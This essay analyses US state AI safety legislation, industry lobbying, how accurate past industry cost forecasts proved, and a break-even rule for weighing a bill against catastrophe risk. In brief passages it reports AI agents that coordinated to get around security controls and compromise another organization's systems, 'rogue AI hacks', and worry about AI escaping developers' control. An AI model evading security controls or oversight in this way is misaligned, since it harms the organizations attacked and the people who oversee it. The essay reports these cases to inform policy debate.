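Republican-led states seemed to respond. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) reported in March that Utah's legislature had ended its session without passing any of several bills to regulate AI, including Fiefia's. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis supported limits on companies' use of people's names and images in AI systems, but the bills made little progress in the state House. The Speaker, Daniel Perez, said he would rather let federal regulators take the lead. He seems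 to have been genuinely interested in the subject, since he had set aside a week of committee meetings to discuss AI the previous November.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Public First's Democratic arm, told Bloomberg Government that legislators believed in these bills, but that people at "a choke point", such as a governor or speaker, "get cowed and intimidated". Carson is not neutral, and Perez may have preferred national rules. But Carson's general point is sound, because opponents only have to frighten the person who can block a bill. Ordinary members may then decide that introducing another one is a waste of time.

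The order's effect didn't last. PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation*, which summarizes a Politico article from September 2026, says the order and the super PACs' threats had at first seemed able to halt state legislation. By September the Justice Department still hadn't brought the lawsuits, and lawmakers had come to see the order as ineffective. Fiefia, who had abandoned his bill under pressure from the industry and the White House, planned to bring it back.

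### Party loyalty and industry influence

The White House and much of the industry both wanted a single national standard, so a Republican who dropped a bill in early 2026 may have been trying to please either one. Some Republicans needed no pressure to prefer narrow bills. Capriglione, for example, argues for banning specific harmful uses of AI instead of regulating what it "could theoretically do". Republican-led states did regulate AI, but mostly in narrow ways that the White House was less likely to object to. Texas passed Capriglione's rewritten bill, and Indiana's Republican governor signed restrictions on the use of AI in handling health claims.

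Bloomberg Government found that Democratic-led states had generally moved ahead with broader proposals. Leading the Future and Meta support candidates from both parties, so if campaign money had been the main cause of the stalled bills, those states should have retreated at about the same time. This suggests loyalty to Trump, or fear of him, explains a good part of the difference. Ordinary disagreement between the parties about regulation must explain some of it too.

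The industry clearly has influence of its own, because Democrats also gave way, and loyalty to a Republican president can't explain that. These Democrats include Maroney, Newsom, Hochul and Katie Fry Hester, a Maryland senator whose bills on high-risk AI and chatbots stalled amid industry opposition. Among Democrats, the industry's influence seems to have worked mainly by narrowing or delaying bills.

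The unanimous vote for SB 315 in the Illinois House helps separate the two influences. Republicans there went against the president's wishes and backed a state AI law that two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, supported. But it was an easy vote, because Democrats had enough members to pass the bill without them and a Republican who voted no would have gained little.

### The bills that legislators introduced anyway

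In November 2025 Pluribus News reported that state legislators felt "even more emboldened" as industry opposition grew. Kristen Gonzalez, who chairs the New York Senate's technology committee, said that states had "a mandate" to regulate after defeating the moratorium. These are only statements to a reporter, but states also enacted laws despite the opposition. California enacted SB 53 a month after Leading the Future started. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in the same month as Trump's executive order, although she had first secured a weaker text. Illinois then passed a law with stricter audit requirements than California's or New York's, after Trump had issued the order and the campaign against Bores had begun.

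The California bills of December 2026 are the strongest evidence against the idea that fear of retaliation is keeping AI safety bills off the agenda everywhere. Such fear should have stopped these bills first. AB 1 and SB 27 would go much further than SB 1047, and the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is sponsoring both. Legislators introduced them knowing that Meta had put tens of millions of dollars into state elections, and that the draft Great American AI Act could override parts of both bills.

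Still, California is a poor test of whether threats deter legislators, because Democrats dominate the state and standing up to Trump is popular there. Introducing a bill is also much easier than defending it through a year of hearings. Threats would mostly deter members who were already undecided, in states where nobody else was sponsoring a safety bill, and those members don't give interviews about bills they decided not to write. The evidence shows that threats didn't stop AI legislation altogether, but it doesn't rule out that they delayed or prevented some of it.

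### Public anger and visible incidents

Jeremy Kudon, an industry lobbyist, gave one of the more believable explanations for the change during 2026. He runs the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator support. He said lawmakers were increasingly drawn to the issue as polling turned against AI, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the popularity of rules his members oppose.

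In the election, voters also went against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and 56 percent of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centers had been a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage. Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes outside local races and ballot measures. Both can be right, since someone may care a great deal about data centers and still vote for the same party. Politicians may respond to the anger either way. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the draft Great American AI Act, argued that voters had backed guardrails and that Democrats shouldn't wait until 2028 to deliver them.

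But much of this anger is about electricity bills, jobs and children, and a legislator could answer it without regulating frontier models. Recent incidents explain the content of the California bills better than this anger does. Goli Mahdavi, a lawyer Newsweek interviewed about the bills, mentioned a case in which hundreds of AI agents coordinated to get around security controls and compromised another organization's systems. AB 1 would make developers assess severe threats before using a model internally and before releasing it. SB 27 would make them report monthly on how they divide their computing power between research, safety and serving customers. Few voters have asked for either requirement, but both make sense to someone worried about AI systems escaping their developers' control.

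So incidents probably gave legislators a reason to write stronger frontier bills, and public anger made it safer to introduce them. It probably also became safer because the federal government did not sue and Leading the Future failed to win competitive races. All of this happened within about a year, so nobody can say how much each factor contributed. These changes also don't mean that legislators became better at judging the industry's claims. A member who sponsors a bill because voters are angry about data centers may have examined the case against it no more closely than one who dropped a bill for fear of a super PAC.

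## How earlier industry predictions of harm turned out

A legislator who can't judge a forecast about an AI bill can look at how earlier forecasts fared. Companies have predicted harm from safety and environmental rules since at least the 1960s. Many of those rules took effect anyway, so researchers have been able to compare some of the predictions with the results. These comparisons give a rough idea of how often rules turn out to be affordable after such warnings.

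### Government estimates of cost

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared government agencies' cost predictions for 28 rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety, with the actual costs. The predicted total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for 3. The researchers left out companies' own forecasts because companies have an incentive to exaggerate.

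The total cost of a rule is its cost per unit, such as a factory or a ton of pollution, multiplied by the number of units. The two main federal agencies in the study underestimated cost per unit about as often as they overestimated it. The errors in their totals came largely from wrong estimates of the number of units. Suppose an agency expects 100 factories to spend $200,000 each, but 40 of them ignore the rule. The total is $12 million instead of $20 million, even though the agency got the cost per factory right, and the public gets less protection than promised. Steel companies spent far less than forecast on a 1976 rule for coke ovens, mainly because they didn't fully comply.

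Cheaper methods explain many of the other overestimates. A draft of the same study, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson's *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), gives the example of chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer. In 1986, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was estimating the cost of phasing them out, nobody had a commercial process for making the coolant HFC-134a. From 1991, most new car air conditioners in the United States used it. In *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (2021), Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton looked at studies of 13 EPA rules and found that for nearly 70 percent of them, companies complied in substantially different ways from those the agency had expected.

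An early cost forecast can look less accurate than it was. If an industry's protests delay a rule for several years, engineers can use the time to find cheaper ways to comply. The rule then costs much less than forecast, though the forecast might have been about right if the rule had taken effect immediately. Similarly, a developer who said in 2024 that safety tests were too immature to require could have been right, even if good tests are cheap by 2028.

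Agencies also soften rules shortly before issuing them and don't always update their cost estimates. State legislators could make a similar mistake by comparing the cost predicted in an opponent's letter about a June draft with the cost of the law that passed in September.

An agency that overestimates costs most of the time isn't necessarily biased. Suppose nine rules in ten cost $50 million and the tenth costs $550 million, and nobody can tell in advance which is which. An agency that predicts the average, $100 million, for every rule will be too high nine times and much too low once. Simpson (2011) makes this argument in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*. Simpson also tested agencies' estimates for 18 rules from four countries and found no significant bias in either direction. The estimates were still often badly wrong, with the ratio of predicted to actual cost ranging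 from about 0.2 to 11.

Legislators have reason to worry about the exceptions, because a group whose forecasts of harm are usually too high may still be right about a bill that would do serious damage.

Forecasts of benefits have been unreliable too. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, made 34 comparisons of predictions with results and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. A legislator who discounts the opponents' figures for this reason should probably discount the sponsor's as well.

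### Forecasts by companies

Fewer studies test companies' own forecasts separately. In 1980 the consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett did this for five EPA rules from the 1970s. According to Simpson, industry had overestimated capital costs for four of the rules and the EPA for three. Industry's overestimates were also somewhat larger, but five rules are too few to prove much.

In a 1997 American Prospect article, Eban Goodstein and Hart Hodges listed a dozen rules that had cost less than predicted. In all but one case, the first estimate was at least double the actual cost. Their list mixes company forecasts with those of government agencies and their consultants. They also included the coke oven rule without mentioning that companies hadn't fully complied, which makes the forecasters look somewhat worse than they were.

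Car airbags are one of the better-documented cases. In 1992 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that the federal car safety regulator put the price of a driver's airbag at $220 and the industry put it at about $600. *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Abeles, Burke and colleagues, 2004) reports the results of a study from the same year, in which the regulator's contractors took cars apart to estimate what each component cost. The table compares these figures with two of the examples from *The American Prospect*.

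| Requirement | Industry forecast | Regulator's forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's airbag | About $600 | $220 | $226 to $308 on four models |
| Car air conditioning without CFCs | $650 to $1,200 per car | Not given | $40 to $400 per car |
| Cutting sulfur dioxide from power plants | $1,500 per ton | $750 per ton | Permits sold for about $100 per ton |

The sulfur dioxide forecasts were more accurate than the table suggests, because a larger than expected early supply of permits pushed down the price. Goodstein and Hodges estimated the real cost at an eighth to a quarter of the industry's forecast, and a quarter to a half of the EPA's.

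Companies can produce high cost estimates without making anything up. Abeles and colleagues collected airbag cost forecasts from 1976 to 1982, when debate over a federal requirement was most intense. In 1982 dollars, the carmakers' forecasts averaged $579 per car, while those from the regulator, insurers and others averaged $266. General Motors, which sold about 3.5 million cars a year, estimated $581 per car if it put airbags in 400,000 of them, but only $193 if it put them in nearly all. It was defensible to assume the smaller number because the proposed rule would have let carmakers install cheaper automatic seat belts instead. But a legislator who heard only the $581 estimate would have had a poor idea of what it would cost to require airbags in all cars.

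Legislators can question the assumptions behind a cost estimate without technical training. If a developer says an audit would cost $20 million, legislators can ask whether that is the price of the first audit or the tenth, and how many companies would share the cost of developing the tests.

Supporters of airbags made mistakes too. Abeles and colleagues write that government and advocacy groups often underestimated the cost, and that the regulator overestimated how many lives airbags would save. When the requirement finally took effect, it seems to have had almost no impact on car sales.

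Some industry warnings have been about survival rather than price. In December 1966, Chrysler and Ford predicted that proposed federal safety standards could force carmakers to close plants, according to the newspaper report *Safety Standards May Close Plants* (The Press, 1966). Both companies went on making cars under federal standards for decades. NHTSA, the car safety regulator, has estimated that technologies linked to all its standards added an average of $2,428 to the cost of a 2019 car. However, the companies were warning about the standards as proposed, and they may have been right that they couldn't have met some of those by the deadline.

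The plastics industry made a similar prediction in the 1970s about a strict limit on workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, a toxic gas used to make PVC. The head of Firestone's plastics division said the limit put the industry "on a collision course with economic disaster". A government consultant thought companies couldn't meet the limit. The government imposed it anyway, and within a year a company was selling a new process that removed much of the gas. PVC prices rose by about 6 percent.

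### Warnings that came at least partly true

Some rules have cost far more than expected. In 1972 the EPA estimated that the country needed $12.6 billion of sewage treatment systems, but spending over the next nine years exceeded $160 billion. Goodstein and Hodges concluded that forecasters tend to underestimate the cost of cleaning up pollution and overestimate the cost of preventing it. Harrington and colleagues mention in a footnote that requiring a third brake light on cars also cost about twice what the regulator had predicted.

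The pattern of costs falling below forecasts comes from rules on factories and chemicals, so it may not hold for frontier safety bills, even though they are also meant to prevent harm. Most of these studies also measure only direct costs, such as equipment and operating expenses. The agencies' estimates left out discouraged investment and slower innovation, which are the main harms AI companies warn about.

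Better evidence on those harms comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. Critics had warned that it would burden small firms and discourage new products. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues tested these warnings in a 2022 paper, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law caused about a third of available apps to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect.

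Many apps have hardly any users, so losing a third of them doesn't necessarily mean losing a third of their value. The drop in new apps is more serious. Developers can't reliably tell which of their apps will become popular, so if they launch half as many, users probably miss some that would have succeeded. Janssen and colleagues used a model of the app market to estimate this loss, and concluded that the law would reduce the benefit people get from apps by about a third in the long run. That figure depends heavily on the model and excludes the value of better privacy.

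Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman studied venture investment before and after the GDPR took effect. Compared with American technology firms, European ones closed fewer deals and raised less money per deal. Part of this gap could come from investors moving money from Europe to the United States. That would lower the European figures and raise the American ones, so the gap would overstate the total loss of investment, though European governments would still have reason to be concerned. The study also covers only the short run, and some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would apply the law.

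The GDPR's critics seem to have been right about the direction of its effect, and perhaps about the size. How far this applies to frontier AI depends on who has to comply. The GDPR covers almost any business that handles Europeans' personal data, including a single programmer with a free app, while SB 53 puts its main duties on large developers. Legal fees may lead a programmer to give up on an app, but they are unlikely to make a large developer abandon its main product. The GDPR evidence is more relevant to broad laws like Colorado's original AI Act, which applied to ordinary businesses.

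It could still apply to frontier bills indirectly if, as Li and Lofgren feared, large developers stopped publishing the models that small firms build on.

### Threats to leave or withhold products

Andreessen Horowitz wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that it was not "far-fetched" to expect developers to leave California or withhold their products from the state. The firm's main evidence was that Apple and Meta had just decided to withhold AI products from the EU.

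In June 2024 Apple announced that it would not bring Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, to the EU that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The features reached iPhones in the EU in the spring of 2025, about five months after the American launch. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal Llama model, which handles images as well as text, in the EU. Meta's restriction lasted longer than Apple's delay. Meta launched its AI assistant in Europe in March 2025, but the license for Llama 4, released the following month, still barred companies based in the EU from using the multimodal models directly.

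These threats were real, and Europeans had to wait for some products and go without others. But neither company was responding to an AI safety law. Meta's immediate dispute was with privacy regulators, who had objected to its plan to train models on Europeans' posts. The letter links the two decisions to SB 1047 by noting that the bill's definition of AI resembled the one in the EU's AI Act. That link is weak, since neither company withheld its product over that definition.

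In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the draft AI Act. Within a couple of days he said the company had no plans to leave. By late 2025 OpenAI had signed the EU's voluntary code for AI developers, according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*. The EU changed the act before passing it, so we don't know what OpenAI would have done under the version it objected to.

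As evidence that companies were leaving California, the Andreessen Horowitz letter cited Tesla's move to Texas, HP's move to Houston and Apple's plan for a $1 billion campus in North Carolina. The companies announced these plans in 2020 and 2021, well before California considered a frontier safety bill. The company moving to Houston was Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a separate firm from HP, and it was moving to save costs and recruit talent, according to the headline of the article the letter cites. Apple was adding a site and kept its headquarters in California. These examples support the claim that California is an expensive place to do business, but they give legislators very little evidence of how much an AI safety law would add to that expense.

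A company's threat to leave a state can also have several causes. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California because of opposition to the company's plan to restructure as a more conventional business. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave. The next month, after Newsom had signed SB 53, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced that OpenAI had committed to staying in the state as part of an agreement on the restructuring. SB 53 didn't drive OpenAI away, but the company had reasons to stay that were unrelated to the law. A legislator who took the reported threat as a response to safety regulation would have misread it.

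### SB 53 in its first year

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a document describing how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do about them. Anthropic published its framework for the law in December 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published such frameworks voluntarily before California required them, so it is hard to say what the law itself has cost. A company that already had staff writing and following a framework may have needed only some extra legal work, while one starting from nothing would have needed much more. Harrington and colleagues describe the same problem with pollution rules, where researchers have to guess what companies would have done anyway.

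SB 53 doesn't require developers to report what they spend on compliance. A legislator who wants that figure will have to ask for it and rely on an interested party's answer.

The leading developers have continued to attract investment. In February 2026 Anthropic, based in San Francisco, announced that it had raised $30 billion. Such investment is hard to reconcile with a prediction that regulation would make investors abandon California's AI companies. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect, because investment in AI was growing so fast that a loss of several billion dollars would be difficult to detect. It is also weak evidence about start-ups, most of which don't have to meet the law's main duties.

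The first prominent dispute over compliance concerned whether a company had followed its own safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without the safeguards its framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Only the Attorney General can seek a penalty under SB 53. Because a developer can violate the law by breaking its own commitments, companies have an incentive to promise less, which few people on either side stressed in 2024.

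Another problem was that the law covered too little. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (September 2026) reported that SB 53 did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI, and that Wiener considered this a mistake. Critics of the law had mostly warned that it would require too much of developers. One incident can't show whether the law is too weak overall, but it is an example of what California may have given up by choosing a narrower bill.

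Much of the evidence is still to come. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report from November, treats California as still working out how to implement the law. Its co-authors include Cuéllar, who helped lead the expert group whose advice shaped the law. From 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the safety incidents that developers report, so legislators debating AB 1 and SB 27 may get their first official data mid-session.

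Even good results from SB 53 can't show what SB 1047 would have done, because SB 53 is much milder. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A company willing to publish documents might still have moved its research elsewhere to avoid SB 1047's heavy penalties. If SB 53 turns out to be cheap to comply with, opponents of SB 1047 can reasonably say this is because the legislature removed the expensive parts.

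Experience with SB 53 would also be a poor guide to the costs of SB 27's limits on computing power.

### What happens when a warning stops a bill

All these comparisons leave out rules that governments never issued. As Simpson notes, nobody can observe how accurate the cost estimates for those rules were.

This matters most if legislators are good at spotting harmful bills. Suppose industry warns against 100 bills, 26 of which would do serious harm. Legislators reject 40, including 20 of the harmful ones, so only 6 of the 60 that become law do serious harm. Anyone who studied only those laws would conclude that the industry's warnings were right 10 percent of the time instead of 26 percent, partly because legislators had heeded its warnings about most of the harmful bills.

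If legislators instead rejected bills because of campaign money or fear of lawsuits, the rejected bills might be no worse than the ones that passed. The record of enacted laws would then be a fair guide to how accurate the industry's predictions are. It could even overstate their accuracy, if companies fought hardest against bills that would have cost them a lot but done the public little harm. We can't tell which way the record misleads without knowing why legislators rejected the bills, and we don't know why SB 1047 was rejected.

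Researchers also don't choose rules at random. Harrington and colleagues found that their sample had unusually many rules that used market incentives, such as tradable permits. These rules are easier to study, and economists tend to like them. Agencies had overestimated the cost of nearly all of them. A legislator who repeatedly reads about the sulfur dioxide trading program may think it is typical.

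Sometimes another state's law can provide part of the missing evidence. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, so legislators elsewhere will be able to see what auditors charge and whether any developer stops offering its models there. That would test SB 1047's audit requirement fairly directly, though not the rest of the bill.

Fraas and colleagues recommend that when agencies adopt a rule, they plan how they will evaluate it, including which results to measure and what data they will need. Legislatures could do this for AI safety bills. A committee could ask each company that predicts harm how much it expects to spend, which products it might withhold and by what date, and then print the answers in the bill analysis. The bill could require developers to report their actual spending two years later. If the bill passed, legislators could compare a company's forecast with the result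 the next time it testified.

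## Weighing the cost of a bill against the risk it addresses

A legislator who knew exactly how often industry warnings come true would still have to decide how much that matters for a particular bill. A 50 percent chance of modest harm may be worth accepting if the bill makes a catastrophe much less likely. Rejecting a bill is safer only if the expected damage from losing a good bill is smaller than the expected damage from passing a bad one. Kousser's suggestion to KQED that unsure officials may see a veto as the safer step leaves out this comparison.

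In *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047*, Bailey (2024) wrote that the veto illustrated "a cautious approach to regulating a new technology". Bailey was thinking of the danger of clumsy regulation, while Nathan Calvin called the veto a gamble because of the danger of the models.

### Who gets blamed for which mistake

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar choice with new medicines, where it can err by approving a drug that kills people or by rejecting one that would have saved them. In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) argue that the agency worries far too much about the first mistake, partly because it wants to avoid blame. Families know whom to blame when an approved drug kills a patient, but patients who die waiting for a drug usually never learn that it would have helped.

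Viscusi and Zeckhauser express this bias as a weight, *w*, on each death that a drug causes, compared with a weight of 1 on each life it saves. Suppose a drug saves 30 people for every 10 it kills. An agency that counts all lives equally would approve it, but one with a *w* of 4 would count the 10 deaths as 40 and refuse.

A legislator with the same bias against acting would reject safety bills, because passing a bill is an act and letting it die usually isn't. The bias that keeps new drugs off the market would then leave new AI models free of rules, so an official's reluctance to act is a poor guide to which choice protects the public.

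Voters may make the bias worse. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in American counties from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but, on average, not for spending on preparation, even though a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Likely reasons are that nobody can see how bad a flood would have been without the levee, and that the benefit may arrive after the politician who funded the preparation has left office. Both reasons also apply to a law meant to prevent AI catastrophes.

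The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarizes a 2022 study, reports that legislators tend to overestimate how much the public cares about relief. Both findings could be true if voters value preparation but rarely notice who provided it.

Who gets blamed, and for what, can also change. Complaints that Americans were getting new drugs later than Europeans helped persuade Congress to speed up FDA reviews, and the median review of a standard drug fell from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 in 2003. After an AI disaster, it would be much easier to identify and blame a governor who had vetoed a safety bill than a legislator who had quietly decided not to write one.

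### A break-even rule

A legislator who wants to set blame aside can compare the average loss a bill would prevent with the average loss it would cause. The bill is worth passing if

**p × r × L > q × C**

where

- *p* is the chance of a catastrophe if the bill fails,
- *r* is the share of that risk the bill would remove,
- *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens,
- *q* is the chance that the industry's warning is right, and
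- *C* is the cost to the public if it is.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and the bill would reduce its probability by a tenth. Suppose also that the industry's warning has a 50 percent chance of being right, and that the bill would then cost the public $10 billion. The bill's expected cost is $5 billion. Its expected benefit is $100 billion multiplied by *p*, the probability of a catastrophe without the bill. The two are equal when *p* is 5 percent, so the bill is worth passing if the legislator thinks a catastrophe is more likely than that.

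The track record of the group giving the warning affects *q*. If the warning came from the habitual objector in the earlier example, *q* would be 23 percent and the break-even *p* would be 2.3 percent. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Break-even chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| *q* is 23% instead of 50% | 2.3% |
| *r* is 2% instead of 10% | 25% |
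| *C* is $50 billion instead of $10 billion | 25% |
| *L* is $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion | 0.5% |

*C* covers harm to the public, so it leaves out profits a developer would have made from a model too dangerous to release. It also leaves out routine compliance costs, which companies pay even if their warning turns out to be wrong. If these costs came to $500 million, including them would raise the break-even chance from 5 to 5.5 percent.

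Fear of blame would raise the threshold much further. A legislator who counted harm from a bad bill three times as heavily as harm from having no bill would need *p* to exceed 15 percent. If *p* were 10 percent, that legislator would reject a bill whose expected benefit was twice its expected cost.

Ignorance alone isn't a reason to reject a bill. Some people assign a 50 percent probability to any claim they can't judge. Someone who does this with the industry's warning, setting *q* at 50 percent, should do the same with the warning of catastrophe, and a *p* of 50 percent is ten times the break-even figure. I wouldn't trust either estimate, and I use them only to show that the same ignorance has to count on both sides.

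The rule is also useful for judging single clauses. The August 2024 edit to SB 1047's shutdown duty addressed a real objection while giving up little safety, so it lowered *q* and barely changed *r*. The edit to SB 53's rule on stolen model weights lowered *r*, and it's hard to see what public cost it avoided.

### Matching periods and the chance to repeal

The chance of catastrophe and the cost of the bill have to cover the same period. Suppose *p* is the chance of a catastrophe within five years, but the $10 billion is the bill's cost for a single year. Over five years the bill would cost $50 billion, and the break-even chance would be 25 percent instead of 5 percent.

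The cost of a bill and the loss it might prevent also have to be counted for the same people. About 12 percent of Americans live in California. If a catastrophe's costs fell evenly across the country, and a state senator counted the whole cost of the bill but only Californians' share of the loss, the break-even chance would rise to about 42 percent. A state that weighs only its own interests will therefore underinvest in preventing national disasters. This is a reasonable argument for federal rules, but it doesn't justify having no rules while Congress decides.

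The power to repeal a law lowers *C*. In the original example, if the $10 billion of damage built up evenly over five years, legislators who recognized it and repealed the law after two years would limit it to $4 billion, and the break-even chance would fall to 2 percent. Repeal would also end the law's protection three years early, which raises the break-even chance to about 2.9 percent.

A sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, makes a bad law easier to remove, but it also lets opponents end a good law by blocking its renewal. If legislators fear blame for acting more than for doing nothing, they are more likely to let the law expire, whereas an ordinary law stays in force if they do nothing. A required review after two years, with data from the companies, would keep some of the benefit without the risk of a good law expiring.

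Neither device helps with damage that repeal can't undo. A laboratory that has moved to another state may stay there.

### Current estimates of the risk

The most useful recent figures for *p* come from Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025 they questioned 272 experts over three rounds, showing them one another's anonymous reasoning between rounds. The experts estimated the chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030, meaning more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm to society such as the collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, and again assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

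| Source of harm | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |

These two categories overlap, so a legislator shouldn't add their figures. Each figure in the first column is about four times the 5 percent break-even chance. The drop between the columns suggests a rough ceiling for *r*. The experts thought sensible measures everywhere would remove a little over 40 percent of the risk, and a single state's law would presumably remove much less.

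The comparison depends heavily on *L*. The study counts a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe, and if *L* were that size, the break-even chance would be 50 percent and the bill would not be worth its cost. For a million deaths, *L* would be at least $10 trillion and the break-even chance at most 0.5 percent, because American agencies typically value preventing one death at $10 million or more. The study doesn't separate these cases. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the figures describe what experts believe, and that different experts may have imagined different safeguards.

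Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, from 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, but these are for a catastrophe that kills about 800 million people. Estimates of extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control of its future, vary even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The survey question set no time limit, so the answers can't be applied directly to a rule about the next five years. The audience at the Harvard event described in the paper gave an average of about 50 percent beforehand, probably because worried people were more likely to attend.

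An aide who asks a chatbot will get a more consistent answer. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 models given the researchers' question had a median answer of 10 percent, with nine in ten answers between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The models learned from much of the same text, so their answers are closer to one opinion than to 241 independent ones.

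Some of the best-known estimates come from people with a stake in the debate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as giving a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists three more:

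- Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent.
- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent, without giving a period.
- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

A company's staff rarely say that its products might kill everyone, which makes these warnings more credible. But the warnings also make the products sound powerful, and Anthropic supports some of the bills. A legislator should treat them as evidence from interested parties, just like a trade association's forecast of lost jobs.

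A legislator only has to decide whether *p* is above or below the break-even figure, so the spread in estimates matters less than it seems to. Sunstein (2024), a Harvard law professor, argues in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that if a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, officials should adopt it even if they can't say which benefit is most likely. Similarly, a legislator who is confident that *p* lies between 8 and 20 percent already knows it exceeds a 5 percent threshold, but one whose range is 1 to 20 percent needs a better estimate. Sunstein doubts, however, that anyone can give a meaningful probability of AI causing horrific harm in the next 50 years.

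### What a legislature gains by waiting

If the evidence is poor, legislators may prefer to wait for more. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) gave an economic basis for this preference. Keeping options open has value when a decision can't be undone and better information is coming. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

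Suppose a dam would be worth $60 million if a state built it now, or $55 million if it built it next year. The valley it would flood is worth either $100 million or nothing, with equal chances, and a survey next year will show which. Building now yields $60 million, and never building yields $50 million on average. If the state waits for the survey, it can keep the valley if it is valuable and build the dam if it is not, which yields $77.5 million on average, more than either choice made now.

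Some costs of regulation are permanent, including money spent on equipment with no other use and start-ups that are never founded. Opponents of a bill can therefore argue that the state should learn more about safety tests before it makes companies pay for them, which was close to Lofgren's position on SB 1047.

Supporters of a bill can also argue from irreversibility. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded or revive the victims of a biological weapon, while a law is usually easier to undo.

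I find the supporters' version stronger for light bills, because developers go on training and releasing models while a legislature waits to regulate AI, whereas the valley stays as it was while the state waits for its survey. The closest equivalent to leaving the valley alone would be a pause in development, such as the moratorium in California's SB 11, and a pause would itself do permanent harm, since patients would die waiting for any treatment it delayed.

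Delaying a decision on a bill can also hurt the companies. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, discusses the link between Arrow and Fisher's idea and later work on investment, in which a firm gains by postponing an irreversible project until it knows more about the returns. A developer that expects a safety law but doesn't know what it will require may put off building in the state until legislators decide.

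Waiting is most useful when legislators can say what they expect to learn and when. California's first official summary of AI incidents is due in 2027, which might justify delaying a clause they are unsure about for a few months. A call for more research with no date justifies very little delay. A disclosure law can also produce the missing evidence once in force. Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that when two options look equally risky on average, officials should prefer the less familiar one, because they can learn from it and change course. That reasoning favors trying an uncertain law that the state can repeal. It can also favor trying an uncertain technology, but only if people would survive its first failure.

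### Precaution on both sides

Under the precautionary principle, officials shouldn't wait for proof before preventing serious harm. Its best-known version comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, under which "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*). Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that this principle, together with the right to life, already obliges countries to regulate AI that might cause human extinction.

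The Rio version of the precautionary principle rules out the bad argument that a legislature must do nothing until scientists agree. It doesn't determine which bills to pass, because a measure must still be cost-effective, so the dispute over *C* remains.

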